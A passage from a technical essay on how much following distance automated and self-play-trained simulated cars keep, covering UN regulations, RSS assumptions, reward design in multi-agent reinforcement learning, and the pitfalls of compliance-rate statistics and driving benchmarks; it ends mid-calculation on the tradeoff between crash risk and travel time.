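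The two-second rule is the usual rule of thumb for meeting such laws. *Distance between vehicles*, a survey by the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR), reports that Estonia uses it this way. Estonian law requires enough distance to avoid a collision if the car ahead suddenly brakes or stops. Denmark has tried painting arrows on the road at a few sites, spaced so that a driver who can see two of them is two seconds behind the car ahead.

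Australian guidance is stricter. NRSPP's *Correct Following Distance* (2025), from a national road-safety partnership, recommends a gap of three seconds, or 45 metres at 15 m/s. To measure this gap, the driver picks a fixed object such as a sign and counts from zero when the vehicle ahead passes it.

A two-second gap is enough for most emergency stops when both cars are travelling at the same speed. At 15 m/s, if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the following car at 6 m/s², a driver following at that gap has 1.7 seconds to react. The Finnish road-safety organisation Liikenneturva reports in *Safe distance* that most drivers keep a gap of only about one second, which it considers too short in practice.

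### Rules for automated cars

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, is more specific than most national laws. At 15 m/s, it sets a minimum time gap of 1.54 seconds for a car and 2.28 seconds (34 metres) for a bus or lorry. Its table of minimum gaps stops at 60 km/h, and above that speed the system must keep the minimum distance set by the country it is driving in. Where national law describes only the purpose of the gap, the manufacturer has to turn that description into a number.

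The regulation also requires a car to avoid hitting a lead car that brakes fully, and the minimum gap may not be enough for that. At 15 m/s, the minimum gap is 23.1 metres. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the following car can brake at 6 m/s², the following car has 1.2 seconds to respond. A system with a delay of 1.7 seconds would need a gap of about 30 metres.

If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore the gap at the next opportunity. Except in an emergency, it must avoid braking harshly so that it does not set off a wave of braking behind it.

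The regulation's lane-change rule combines the speed-matching distance with a reserve. When an automated car moves into a lane where a faster car is approaching, the approaching car must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². It starts braking after a delay of 0.4 seconds if the automated car had a clear view of it beforehand, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. The gap must never fall below the distance the automated car covers in one second. For an approaching car at 20 m/s and an automated car at 15 m/s, the required gap is

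5 × 0.4 + 25/6 + 15 = 21.2 metres,

or 26.2 metres with the longer delay. The speed-matching part is only 4.2 metres. The one-second reserve supplies 15 metres, and it still applies when the two speeds are equal.

The European Union rule for fully automated vehicles requires "appropriate distances" from other road users but gives no figure for ordinary following. It relies on each country's traffic rules and on the duty to avoid hitting a lead car that brakes fully.

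A broader international rule is close to taking effect. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Such systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

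After the vote, member countries still have six months to object to the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under a treaty notification dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The forum adopted a parallel text for countries under a different treaty, including the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety agency, each of these countries is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into national law. A country that cannot do so must tell the forum why.

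Both texts rely less on fixed tests than Regulation No. 157 does. According to session notes collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they emphasize the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. The safety case would presumably include the manufacturer's choice of following gap and its assumptions about how hard other cars brake.

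### Whether worst-case distances are too cautious

A common objection to RSS and similar rules is that lead cars rarely brake as hard as they can, so a car that always prepares for this will leave more room than it needs. Overly defensive driving can confuse other drivers and hold up traffic, and longer gaps mean fewer cars fit on a road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if b_lead were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Raising b_lead makes the guarantee cover more situations but makes the car less practical to drive among others.

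With the illustrative values, though, RSS is not especially cautious. At 15 m/s it requires 15.0 metres, a time gap of one second, which is about what most Finnish drivers keep according to Liikenneturva. At 100 km/h it requires 35 metres, while those drivers leave roughly 30.

The result depends heavily on the half-second reaction time, which is short for current systems. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the required gap when both cars are travelling at 15 m/s.

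| Changed assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0 m |
| Lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 10.3 m |
| No acceleration during the reaction time | 12.2 m |
| Lead car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 17.8 m |
| Following car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 26.0 m |
| Lead car stops instantly | 29.1 m |

Doubling the reaction time adds 11 metres to the safe distance, while raising the lead car's braking from 8 to 10 m/s² adds less than 3. The complaint that the lead car's assumed braking is extreme therefore concerns one of the less important assumptions, at least at this speed. A car that responds quickly can follow fairly closely and still have room for an emergency stop.

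The table also supports a different objection, that anyone who chooses the parameters can choose the answer. The Gipps condition is even more flexible. With the textbook's typical city values, including a reaction time of 1.1 seconds and braking of only 1 m/s², a car at 15 m/s needs 81 metres behind a car at 10 m/s, instead of the 19.9 metres in the earlier table. Two studies could therefore report very different compliance rates for the same recorded driving without either making a mistake.

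Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, because they determine what a driver may reasonably assume about everyone else. They would allow different values for human drivers and automated cars, and for dry, wet and icy roads. If a wet road halves both braking rates in the example, the required gap rises from 15.0 to 22.3 metres.

That seems a good answer for law, where somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. For research, it is probably enough to publish the parameter values and repeat the calculation with different ones. The speed-matching test needs this too, because setting the reaction time and the lead car's braking to zero is also a choice of parameters.

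## How a gap emerges from rewards for arriving and penalties for crashing

The cars that Pal and colleagues studied were trained without any of these safe-distance formulas. To see where a gap could come from, we need to look at what the cars could sense and do, and at what earned or lost them reward.

### What each car could sense and do

The simulated cars drove on synthetic four-way intersections, straight highways and real intersections from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. The following-distance result comes from the nuScenes intersections. Each car started at a random position with a random destination it could reach.

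Each car had a simulated LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with beams of light. It sent out rays at evenly spaced angles, and each ray returned the distance to the nearest object within 50 metres, but not whether that object was a car or a wall. The cars had no brake lights. They could judge each other's intentions only from movement, except in one experiment with a channel resembling turn signals.

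The 50-metre range was probably not a limitation. With braking of 6 m/s², it is enough for a car closing at 24 m/s (86 km/h) to match the lead car's speed, and that closing speed is fast for an intersection.

A single scan contains distances but no speeds, so the policy received the scans from five past timesteps together. If the ray pointing straight ahead measures 30 metres in one scan and 29.5 metres a tenth of a second later, the cars are closing at 5 m/s. A third reading shows whether the closing speed is changing, so the policy could use it to detect that the lead car has started to brake. Nobody programmed this subtraction, so the network had to learn something equivalent.

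To imitate imperfect vision, the researchers set a random share of the rays to zero at every timestep. Estimating the closing speed from one ray takes at least two good readings out of five. A given ray provides at least two 98% of the time if a quarter of the rays are missing, 81% if half are, and 37% if three quarters are. Neighbouring rays often hit the same car, so the real loss of information is smaller. Still, Pal and colleagues found that training went poorly at 75% noise in the lane-keeping experiment.

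The policy also received the car's own speed, the distance and direction to its destination, and a number for any traffic signal the car was facing. The signal's three states were represented as 0, 0.5 and 1, with no indication of which one meant stop.

In the simpler version of the environment, the policy only selected an acceleration from a fixed set of values, and the car moved along a predetermined track. In the other version, a second policy observed the scene once, at the start, and selected a smooth curve for the car to follow. The acceleration policy then controlled the car's acceleration along it. Pal and colleagues report that the following gap appeared in both versions.

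In both versions, a car could not leave its path once it was moving. If it came up behind a slower car, it could only slow down or hit it, whereas a human driver can often change lanes.

### The reward in full

At each timestep, a car received

reward = arrived − crashed − (1/N) × (change in action / largest action) − (1/N) × (distance left / distance at start),

where N is the number of timesteps in a full episode. "Arrived" is 1 at the moment the car reaches its destination and 0 otherwise. "Crashed" is 1 the first time the car hits something or leaves the road, and the simulation then ends for that car. The third term discourages jerky driving. The last one is a charge for every moment the car has not yet arrived, and it is larger when the car is further away.

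In a 100-timestep episode, a car that drives smoothly at a steady speed and arrives after 50 steps accumulates a distance penalty of 0.25, for a total reward of 0.75. If it crashes halfway along the same route, its total reward is −1.19. A car also gets a penalty if it stays parked for the whole episode, for a total reward of −1.

No term in the reward depends on the distance to the car ahead. A car 1 metre behind another receives the same reward at that moment as a car 30 metres behind, if both have the same share of their route left and drive equally smoothly. Other cars affect the reward directly only in a collision.

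When two cars collided, each received a penalty of 1, whoever was to blame. The stated aim of training was to maximise the sum of all the cars' rewards, which a rear-end crash reduced by 2. This gave lead cars a reason not to brake sharply in front of another car. Some of the safety between two cars may therefore have come from how the lead car drove, which a measurement of the gap does not capture.

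### How training changed the driving

One network drove all the cars, choosing each car's actions from that car's own observations. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward a car is likely to collect from its present situation onward. An action's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the critic's estimate. A positive advantage means the action turned out better than expected, and PPO makes such actions more likely.

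"Proximal" refers to a limit on how far one update should move the policy. Suppose the policy has a 20% probability of braking in some situation, and braking turns out better than expected. With a limit of one fifth, a common choice, the update gains nothing by raising that probability above 24%. The next batch of driving shows whether braking more often helps. Without the limit, a few lucky or unlucky episodes could change the driving drastically.

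During training, the critic received the observations of all the cars, which helps because a crash may depend on something the following car's sensors cannot detect, such as a third vehicle in front of the lead car. The number of cars kept changing as some reached their destinations and new ones appeared, so the critic used an average of their encoded observations. After training, the critic is no longer used, and each car drives using only its own sensors.

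A good path depends on how the car will drive along it, so for the version with a second policy, the researchers trained the two policies in turn, holding one fixed while they adjusted the other. They scored the path policy on the total reward from the drive that followed.

### How close following loses value

We can work out from the algorithm how a gap forms. In the earlier example, a car at 15 m/s approaches a lead car at 10 m/s, and the speed-matching distance is 2.1 metres.

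Early in training, the car chooses its accelerations almost at random and sometimes hits the lead car. From these episodes, the critic learns to give a low estimate when the car is 1 metre behind the lead car and closing at 5 m/s. At that point, the car can't avoid a crash if the lead car holds its speed.

If the car accelerates when it is 4 metres from the car ahead and ends up 1 metre away, the value estimate drops, so accelerating has a negative advantage even before any crash. Braking at 4 metres keeps the estimate high and becomes more likely. As training continues, the low estimates spread back to the last point at which braking still prevents a crash. That point is the speed-matching distance, Δs²/(2a_max), plus whatever distance the car closes before its next decision. The algorithm never computes this formula, but it learns the boundary because the possible outcomes change there.

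A car that is closer than the speed-matching threshold and cannot steer away will hit a lead car that holds its speed. Cars that rarely crash will therefore meet the threshold nearly all the time, at least behind steady lead cars. Much of the reported 98.45% compliance would follow from the cars having learned not to crash.

When both cars travel at the same speed, the threshold is zero, so the only reason to leave a gap is that the lead car might slow down. Lead cars at an intersection brake for signals and crossing traffic. During training they also brake at random, because PPO samples each action from the policy's current probabilities. When this braking ends in a collision, it lowers the value of following closely. The distance penalty has the opposite effect, because a car that leaves more room may arrive later. The gap should settle where the two effects balance.

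This balance shifts during training, since the lead cars are copies of the same policy. As they improve, they should brake less erratically, and a shorter gap becomes safe enough. A gap learned early in training could therefore shrink later. *TerraZero* calls this kind of mutual adjustment co-adaptation and mentions that it can cause behaviour to drift.

Pal and colleagues did not track this process in their own cars. The best direct evidence for it comes from Gigaflow, a much larger self-play system that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained without any reward for keeping a gap (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). They computed the critic's estimate for a driver placed at every position around a car moving at 10 m/s. When the driver was stationary, the dangerous area was in front of the car. As the driver's speed increased, this area shifted to behind the car, and the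 estimated danger became acute at high closing speeds. The explanation predicts this pattern, although the evidence concerns the critic's estimates and not the gaps the policy kept.

In Gigaflow, the cars learned to avoid collisions early in training. In a test where several highway lanes merged into one, they still drove out of their lanes and crashed after 100 million training steps, summed across all cars. After a billion steps, a thousandth of the full training run, they drove forward without colliding, but they needed about a hundred times as many steps to merge reliably.

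Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the critic could often predict the outcome of orderly driving accurately, which left an advantage close to zero and gave the policy little to learn from. They discarded about 80% of the training data for this reason, which improved the policy. The policy therefore probably learns to keep a gap mostly from near misses and crashes, and very little from long stretches of uneventful following.

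### Which causes the experiments tested

Pal and colleagues name two main causes of the road rules that emerged in their simulations: noisy perception and the density of cars. They tested this for some rules by varying one or the other. Cars trained in denser traffic or with noisier sensors ran fewer red lights. With few cars on the map, the policies settled into a kind of roundabout motion at the intersection, but with eight cars they kept to two lanes on one side of the road. Lane-keeping also became more consistent when a quarter or half of the sensor rays were missing.

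There is no comparable test for the following gap. The paper attributes the gap in one place to "the increased number of training agents", and in another suggests that cars rely on a safety distance because their perception is noisy. Its plots show gaps against closing speed for the trained cars and for human drivers, but not how the gap changes with the number of cars, the amount of noise or the weights in the reward. They also don't show the gap developing during training, although they do show this for giving way to whichever car reached the intersection first.

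Both explanations are plausible, but either factor could lengthen or shorten the gap. More cars mean more practice at following and more crashes from following too closely. They also leave less road for each car, which could force shorter gaps. With noisy sensors, the cars slowed early when approaching an intersection, and similar caution behind a lead car would lengthen the gap. But a car that fails to detect the lead car in time would end up too close.

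An experiment could train separate policies with two, four and eight cars, then measure the gap each keeps behind the same lead car at the same speeds. Using the same test would separate what each policy had learned from the effect of crowding during the test. Similar experiments could vary sensor noise and the size of the crash penalty. They could also let the cars change lanes, since being confined to one path may affect the gap as much as density or noise.

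The Tartu simulations provide some indirect evidence about the crash penalty. Sisask and colleagues gave each car its own penalty weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and included the weight in the car's observation. About 19% of pairs of cars would include at least one with a weight below 0.1, but 49% of collisions involved such a car, so these pairs were roughly four times as likely to collide as the rest. The weight clearly affects how carefully a car drives, but the figures cover all types of collision and do not include following gaps.

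### Three missing settings

Besides a_max, the paper leaves out the timestep and the episode length, and all three affect the gap.

The value of a_max determines both how late a car can start braking and the threshold the researchers used to judge it. The timestep acts as a minimum reaction time, because a car cannot respond between decisions. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a timestep of 0.1 seconds can add half a metre to the distance a car needs, and one of 0.3 seconds can add 1.5 metres.

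The distance penalty is divided by the episode length N, so a one-second delay near the start of a route adds about 0.05 to the penalty if an episode lasts 20 seconds, but only 0.017 if it lasts a minute. The crash penalty is 1 in both cases, so longer episodes should produce policies that tolerate more delay and probably leave longer gaps.

The documentation for the released code does not give these values either. Its home page, *Social Driving*, covers installation. The *Usage Example* page says that more detailed documentation is in preparation and points to a function that lists each environment's adjustable parameters. Someone who installs the software could presumably use that function to find the defaults, but would still need to know whether the published experiments used them.

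### Self-play on a much larger scale

Pal and colleagues describe experiments with up to ten cars at a time. Gigaflow simulated up to 150 road users in each of 38,400 worlds at once, and its largest training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The run took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. *SHRED* (2026), which describes a more recent self-play system for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, names Gigaflow as the closest earlier system trained without human examples.

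Gigaflow's reward has more terms than the earlier one, but still none for following distance. Cars gain reward for reaching waypoints and their final goal, for staying centred and aligned in their lane, and for moving faster than 2.5 m/s. They lose reward for collisions, leaving the road, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and accelerating, braking or turning too sharply. They also receive a tiny penalty for time spent moving.

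The crash penalty is a weight between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. At 15 m/s, the penalty is between 1.5 and 4.5, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Most of the weights are redrawn for each car in each episode, so that cautious and reckless drivers share the road. Each car's policy receives that car's weights but not those of the others.

The pressure to hurry is fairly weak. A reward loses 0.1% of its value for each 0.3-second timestep of delay, so a goal reached ten seconds later is worth about 3% less. Driving faster than 2.5 m/s earns no further reward except by getting the car to its goals sooner.

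The penalty for harsh braking may lengthen the gap. Gigaflow's cars can brake at up to 5 m/s², but they lose reward for braking harder than 3 m/s². A car closing on the one ahead at 5 m/s needs 2.5 metres to match its speed at the higher rate and 4.2 metres at the lower one. To avoid the penalty, a car has to start braking earlier, even though nothing in the reward refers to the car ahead.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some of the traffic unreliable. Up to 10% of the cars braked sharply at arbitrary moments, and up to 5% occasionally failed to detect other vehicles. These cars looked like any others, so the rest could not tell which to avoid. The aim was to train a defensive driver that does not depend on others to cooperate.

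Random braking gives a following car a reason to leave room even when it is travelling no faster than the lead car, a case the speed-matching distance does not account for. It should therefore produce longer gaps than the earlier environment did. The researchers tested the effect of removing various features of the system, but they measured errors on driving benchmarks, not following gaps.

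## How compliance rates are measured and what they show

A compliance rate is the share of recorded states, or of cars, whose gap is at least as long as a chosen threshold. Pal and colleagues calculated separate rates for their trained cars and human drivers, using the speed-matching stopping distance as the threshold for both. They also tested how much room the trained cars left for pedestrians.

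### The reported results

On the nuScenes intersections, the trained cars kept at least the speed-matching distance about 98.45% of the time. Pal and colleagues ran the same calculation on the human driving recorded in nuScenes, checking every point along the trajectories of, by their count, 64,386 labelled cars. The human drivers kept the distance in 99.56% of cases.

They describe the trained cars as violating the distance "slightly more" than human drivers. The violation rates are 1.55% for the trained cars and 0.44% for human drivers. The difference is only 1.11 percentage points, but the trained cars violated the distance about 3.5 times as often. For a safety measure, the ratio seems the better summary if both rates measure the same thing.

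For the pedestrian test, Pal and colleagues added a crosswalk to their straight highway, where up to ten pedestrians crossed at constant speed. Hitting a pedestrian counted as a crash. The threshold was the full stopping distance, because a pedestrian crossing the road does not move along it. Most cars stayed more than 6 metres from the pedestrians, and most also kept the full stopping distance, but Pal and colleagues give no percentage for either.

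Whether 6 metres is enough depends on the car's speed. With braking of 6 m/s² and no reaction time, a car can stop within 6 metres from speeds up to 8.5 m/s (31 km/h). A half-second reaction time lowers that limit to 6 m/s (22 km/h).

### Counting time or counting cars

Pal and colleagues describe their 98.45% compliance rate as a share of time in the text and as a share of agents in a figure caption. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for 100 timesteps, and 1,550 of the 100,000 states are violations. Compliance by time is 98.45%. Compliance by car, the share of cars that never break the threshold, depends on how the violations are distributed. If 155 cars have ten violations each, it is 84.5%. If the violations all come from 16 cars that were too close almost throughout, it is 98.4%.

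They probably meant the share of time, since they describe checking each location along a trajectory and doing the same for the trained cars. If so, the figure does not show how many cars ever came too close.

### States that cannot fail

Two cars travelling at the same speed need no gap under this test, so they pass automatically. The more states with matched speeds a recording contains, the higher its compliance rate.

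A compliance rate of 98.45% corresponds to 155 violations in 10,000 recorded states. If the following car was closing in during only 3,000 of those states, and all the violations occurred then, compliance while closing in would be 2,845 out of 3,000, or 94.8%. With 1,000 closing states, it would be 84.5%. These counts are illustrative, because Pal and colleagues do not report how often the cars were closing in.

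The human figure has the same problem, and the share of states in which human drivers are closing in may well be different. At 0.44%, the human drivers would have 44 violations in 10,000 states. If they were closing in during fewer than about 850 of those states, their violation rate while closing in would exceed the trained cars' 5.2% in the first example. The 3.5-fold difference could therefore shrink or reverse if only closing states were counted.

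Parked cars may inflate the compliance rate, because a parked car behind another parked car has a closing speed of zero and always passes. A data card for the collection, *NuScenes Dataset*, lists 420,226 labels for parked vehicles, 65,975 for stopped ones and 149,203 for moving ones, so about 66% of these labels belong to parked vehicles. Pal and colleagues do not mention removing them.

If the human data included every stationary vehicle, and only moving ones violated the threshold, the human violation rate among moving vehicles would be about 1.9%, higher than the trained cars' 1.55%. If the data excluded parked vehicles but included stopped ones, that human rate would be 1.3%. Both figures assume that cars are parked about as often as vehicles in general. The trained cars had little reason to stand still, since doing so reduced their reward.

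The released code may show whether parked cars counted and which value of a_max applied to the human drivers. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the code under an open licence.

### Other differences between the two groups

For a simulated car, a_max is the strongest braking the simulator allows. Recorded human drivers have no such setting, so researchers have to choose a value. A project team at Carnegie Mellon University analysed 103,173 training scenes from nuPlan, another large collection of recorded driving, and found a maximum braking of 4.84 m/s². In 75.7% of the scenes, braking stayed below 3 m/s².

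Those drivers could presumably have braked harder in an emergency, so 4.84 m/s² is not a physical limit. Still, using it instead of 6 m/s² would lengthen every threshold by 24%, and using 3 m/s² would double them all. A difference in a_max between the two groups could change the comparison considerably.

Low speeds also make the test easier. Moving cars in nuScenes average 6.6 m/s, according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection. With braking of 6 m/s², a car at that speed can stop in 3.6 metres, so it passes the speed-matching test from 4 metres back even if the car ahead is stationary. At 15 m/s it would need almost 19 metres. The human rate also covers trajectories from the whole collection, while the trained cars drove only at intersections.

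The simulator records each car's exact position, but people had to label the cars in nuScenes. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators marked each object with a box in frames half a second apart, with interpolation between boxes to speed up the work. The team then discarded any box that contained no lidar or radar points, since the object was probably hidden or far away.

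Small labelling errors matter when speed is calculated from the change in position between frames. If labels are half a second apart and two successive boxes are each 10 centimetres off in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 0.4 m/s. If the lead car has no box, the calculation may use a vehicle further ahead and find a gap that is much too long. Labels half a second apart can also miss a brief violation.

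### Why many human violations may be harmless

A violation rate of 0.44% means one human state in 227 failed the test, but rear-end crashes are far less common than that. So in most of these cases, either something other than braking prevented the crash or there was no danger. The cars may have been separating or crossing paths, the value of a_max may have been too low, or the labels may have been wrong.

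*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024), a separate study of human driving, supports this suspicion. Kurenkov and colleagues looked for low times to collision in four collections of recorded traffic. They moved each vehicle forward along the path it took, assuming its current speed and acceleration, and checked every half second for an overlap. They counted a time to collision below 2 seconds as critical.

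A 2-second time-to-collision threshold is a stricter test than the speed-matching distance at closing speeds below 24 m/s, assuming an a_max of 6 m/s². At 5 m/s, for example, it requires a gap of 10 metres, while the speed-matching distance is 2.1 metres. More drivers should therefore fail the time-to-collision test.

The share of critical agents was 0.00% in nuPlan and in DeepUrban, a set of drone recordings. It was 0.05% to 0.06% in data from Lyft and about 0.4% in Argoverse 2. Kurenkov and colleagues also found impossibly high speeds in the Lyft and Argoverse 2 data, reaching almost 100 m/s in Lyft's, whereas the top speeds in nuPlan and DeepUrban were plausible. The two collections with plausible speeds are the ones with almost no critical cases, which suggests that noise produces many of the critical cases in the other two.

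The comparison with nuScenes is rough because the roads, drivers and units differ. But the human violation rate of 0.44% on the easier test seems to reflect measurement problems more than how people drive. The same problems with the formula could explain part of the trained cars' 1.55%, though labelling errors could not, because the simulator has none.

### Runs of violations

A simulator records each car many times a second, so one close approach can produce several violations in a row. The 155 violations in the earlier example could be 155 separate events, or 31 events that each last five timesteps.

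The 95% confidence interval for the violation rate would run from about 1.3% to 1.8% if all 10,000 states were independent, but from about 1.1% to 2.2% with 31 independent events. It would be wider still if a few cars or a few crowded episodes caused most of the events. Sampling the same drives more often adds states but very little information, so a narrower interval requires more drives.

Training also adds uncertainty, because the same method can produce a somewhat different policy depending on the random numbers used. Pal and colleagues report that cars respected the right of way 85.25 ± 8.9% of the time, but they give no range for the following distance.

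The duration of a violation means different things under different thresholds. If a car is closing in at 5 m/s from less than the speed-matching distance, then within 0.83 seconds the cars touch, the lead car speeds up, or one of them leaves the path. A speed-matching violation that lasts several seconds is therefore probably harmless, such as when a lead car pulls away quickly from a short gap. A long violation of a time-gap threshold, however, means sustained tailgating.

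A crash hardly affects a rate based on time, because dangerous violations are short. A car that closes at 5 m/s without braking covers the last 2.1 metres in 0.42 seconds. If the simulator records ten states per second, the crash adds about four violations, and then the simulation ends for that car.

If all 155 violations came about this way, they would represent about 39 crashes. If each car contributes 50 states on average, 10,000 states cover 200 cars, so almost a fifth of the cars would have hit another car while compliance stayed at 98.45%. The true number of crashes was presumably far lower, but Pal and colleagues do not report a collision rate alongside this result.

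A compliance rate also treats near misses and hopeless cases alike. One way to measure the depth of a violation is the speed at which the cars would touch if the following car braked as hard as possible from that moment and the lead car held its speed:

impact speed = √(Δs² − 2a_max × gap).

Compliance rates count every violation equally, whatever the impact speed. At a closing speed of 5 m/s and an a_max of 6 m/s², a gap of 2 metres gives an impact speed of 1 m/s, which would hardly dent a bumper, while a gap of half a metre gives 4.4 m/s (16 km/h).

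### Human drivers and the three-second rule

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) uses a score that does take depth into account. It quantifies Germany's emergency-stop requirement with the three-second rule recommended in the United States. The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each from six American cities.

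Each vehicle received a score once a second, based on how far it would travel in three seconds at its current speed. If another vehicle was within that distance, the score was the actual distance between them divided by the three-second distance. For example, a car that should leave 9 metres and leaves 8.5 scores 0.94. If no other vehicle was that close, the score was 1.

The average score was 0.867. Just over half of the drivers scored 1, nearly 80% scored above 0.75, and hardly any scored below 0.4. A steady score of 0.75 corresponds to a time gap of 2.25 seconds, and a steady score of 0.4 to a gap of 1.2 seconds.

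The average score is not a compliance rate, because a driver who always stays 2.6 seconds behind the car ahead scores 0.867 without ever complying with the three-second rule. The average also includes drivers on empty roads, who score 1 without following anyone. It is unclear how many of the fully compliant drivers had a lead car.

Bogdoll and colleagues removed some of the easy cases. They left out vehicles below 5 km/h, since these are usually parked, queuing or waiting at a light, and compared only vehicles heading in a similar direction. They also traced a small cluster of scores near zero to detection errors, mostly overlapping vehicles.

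| Study | Requirement | Unit | Human drivers who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Speed-matching distance | Points along trajectories | 99.56% |
| Kurenkov and colleagues | Time to collision of at least 2 s | Agents | 99.58% to 100.00% |
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Time gap of at least 3 s | Drivers, over a whole scenario | Just over 50% |

The recordings differ, but drivers in one collection are unlikely to be so much worse than drivers in the others, so most of the difference in compliance rates must come from the requirement itself. A human compliance rate is a useful baseline for a learned policy only if both use the same threshold. A rate near 100% can simply mean that the threshold is easy to meet.

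### Rules with a margin

Some researchers write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. Bogdoll and colleagues describe earlier work that used this approach to measure both whether a rule was satisfied and by how much. The earlier researchers estimated these margins from their own simulation, so the results do not show how people actually drive.

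For the rule "the gap is always at least the threshold", the margin is the smallest value of the gap minus the threshold during the whole drive. If a car needs a gap of 2.1 metres, its margin is −0.1 metres if the gap falls to 2.0 metres and −1.6 metres if it falls to 0.5 metres. The margin shows whether the car ever broke the rule and by how much, but one bad label can ruin the score of an otherwise careful drive.

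The language can also handle duration, so it can distinguish a gap that is briefly too short from one that stays too short, which a plain compliance rate can't do. For example, a rule might allow a short gap as long as the car restores the required distance within three seconds, which would avoid blaming a driver for someone else's cut-in.

### Following distance in driving benchmarks

Benchmarks for driving policies usually fold following distance into a broader score. One example is NAVSIM, which simulates a policy's planned trajectory among other vehicles that do not react to it. According to *Supplementary Materials for SafeDrive* (2026), a collision or lane departure makes the whole score zero, and the remaining subscores form a weighted average. *Driving on Registers* (2026) gives the general form, which both versions of the benchmark share:

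score = product of the penalty terms × weighted average of the behaviour terms.

Time to collision is one of the behaviour terms, alongside progress and comfort. A policy that follows too closely but does not crash therefore loses some points, and it can partly make up for them by getting further along its route. Two policies with the same total score may leave very different gaps to the car ahead, and only the separate subscores would show the difference.

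Time to collision has no agreed threshold. Kurenkov and colleagues found values from 1.5 to 4 seconds in the literature, which correspond to gaps of 7.5 to 20 metres at a closing speed of 5 m/s. Even the shortest of these gaps is more than three times the speed-matching distance at that closing speed.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) introduced BehaviorBench, which does not score following distance. A drive scores zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, lane alignment makes up 50% of the score, staying centred 30% and comfort 20%. BehaviorBench uses time to collision only to choose test scenarios, where moments below 3 seconds help identify difficult traffic.

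The benchmark shows why results should be reported separately for each type of scenario, since an average can hide a reversal in which planner scores higher. Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners on 1,000 random scenarios and on 1,000 with a lot of interaction between vehicles. With other cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based planner called PDM beat a learned policy by 63.9 points to 58.1 on the random set, but the learned policy won by 45.1 to 24.1 on the interactive set. They also trained the learned policy three times and reported the spread, which was 1.6 points on the random set and 2.6 on the interactive set.

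In log replay, the recorded cars cannot react, so one may drive into the back of the tested car because the recorded driver had an empty road ahead. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore report both all collisions and at-fault collisions, which the tested car caused. For their policy trained without human data, the rates were 2.7% ± 0.5 points for all collisions and 2.1% ± 0.5 points for at-fault collisions. The at-fault rate is more relevant to following distance, because the gap a car leaves in front does little to stop other cars from running into it.

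Realism scores, unlike compliance rates, measure how closely simulated road users behave like recorded ones. Waymo, the robotaxi company, runs a challenge that scores them this way. The challenge compares distributions of features such as speed and acceleration, so a simulated driver does not have to copy anyone's exact trajectory. These measures of motion make up 20% of the total score, as Cornelisse explains in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*.

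A high realism score does not show that a policy leaves a safe gap. If human drivers often follow at one second, a policy that always leaves three seconds will score lower on realism than one that reproduces the tailgating. Realism scores and compliance rates are both useful for a car that shares the road with people, but neither can replace the other.

### What a comparable report would include

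Other researchers could compare a new policy with an older one, or with human drivers, if the report of a compliance rate included the following:

- **The threshold and every parameter in it.** For the speed-matching distance, that means a_max, a reaction time even if it is zero, and the treatment of a lead car that is pulling away. Human drivers and trained cars should have the same values, or the report should explain why they differ.
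- **The unit.** The share of time and the share of cars that ever violate the threshold are both informative, and they cost almost nothing to calculate from the same recording.
- **The rate while closing in**, with the number of states behind it. The report should also state the minimum speed and whether parked cars count. For a time-gap rule, the equivalent is the rate among cars that have a lead car within a stated distance.
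- **Results for each scenario**, including the range of speeds. Intersections at 6 m/s and motorways at 30 m/s need separate figures.
- **Uncertainty based on independent drives**, not timesteps, and on several training runs.
- **The depth and duration of violations**, for example the distribution of impact speeds.
- **Collisions in the same drives**, both in total and at fault, with the number of cars that took part.

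## The tradeoff between collision risk and travel time

A car that leaves a longer gap has more room to avoid hitting the car ahead, but it arrives later. In training, the reward determines how much delay avoiding a crash is worth.

### The price of a crash

Under Pal and colleagues' reward function, a car that crashes loses up to 2 points, a penalty of 1 plus the arrival reward of 1 that it can no longer collect. In an episode of N timesteps, each timestep of delay loses the car at most 1/N points, and the loss is largest at the start of the route.

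Suppose an episode has 200 timesteps. Ten timesteps of delay then cost at most 0.05, so they pay off if they reduce the probability of a crash by more than

0.05/2 = 0.025,

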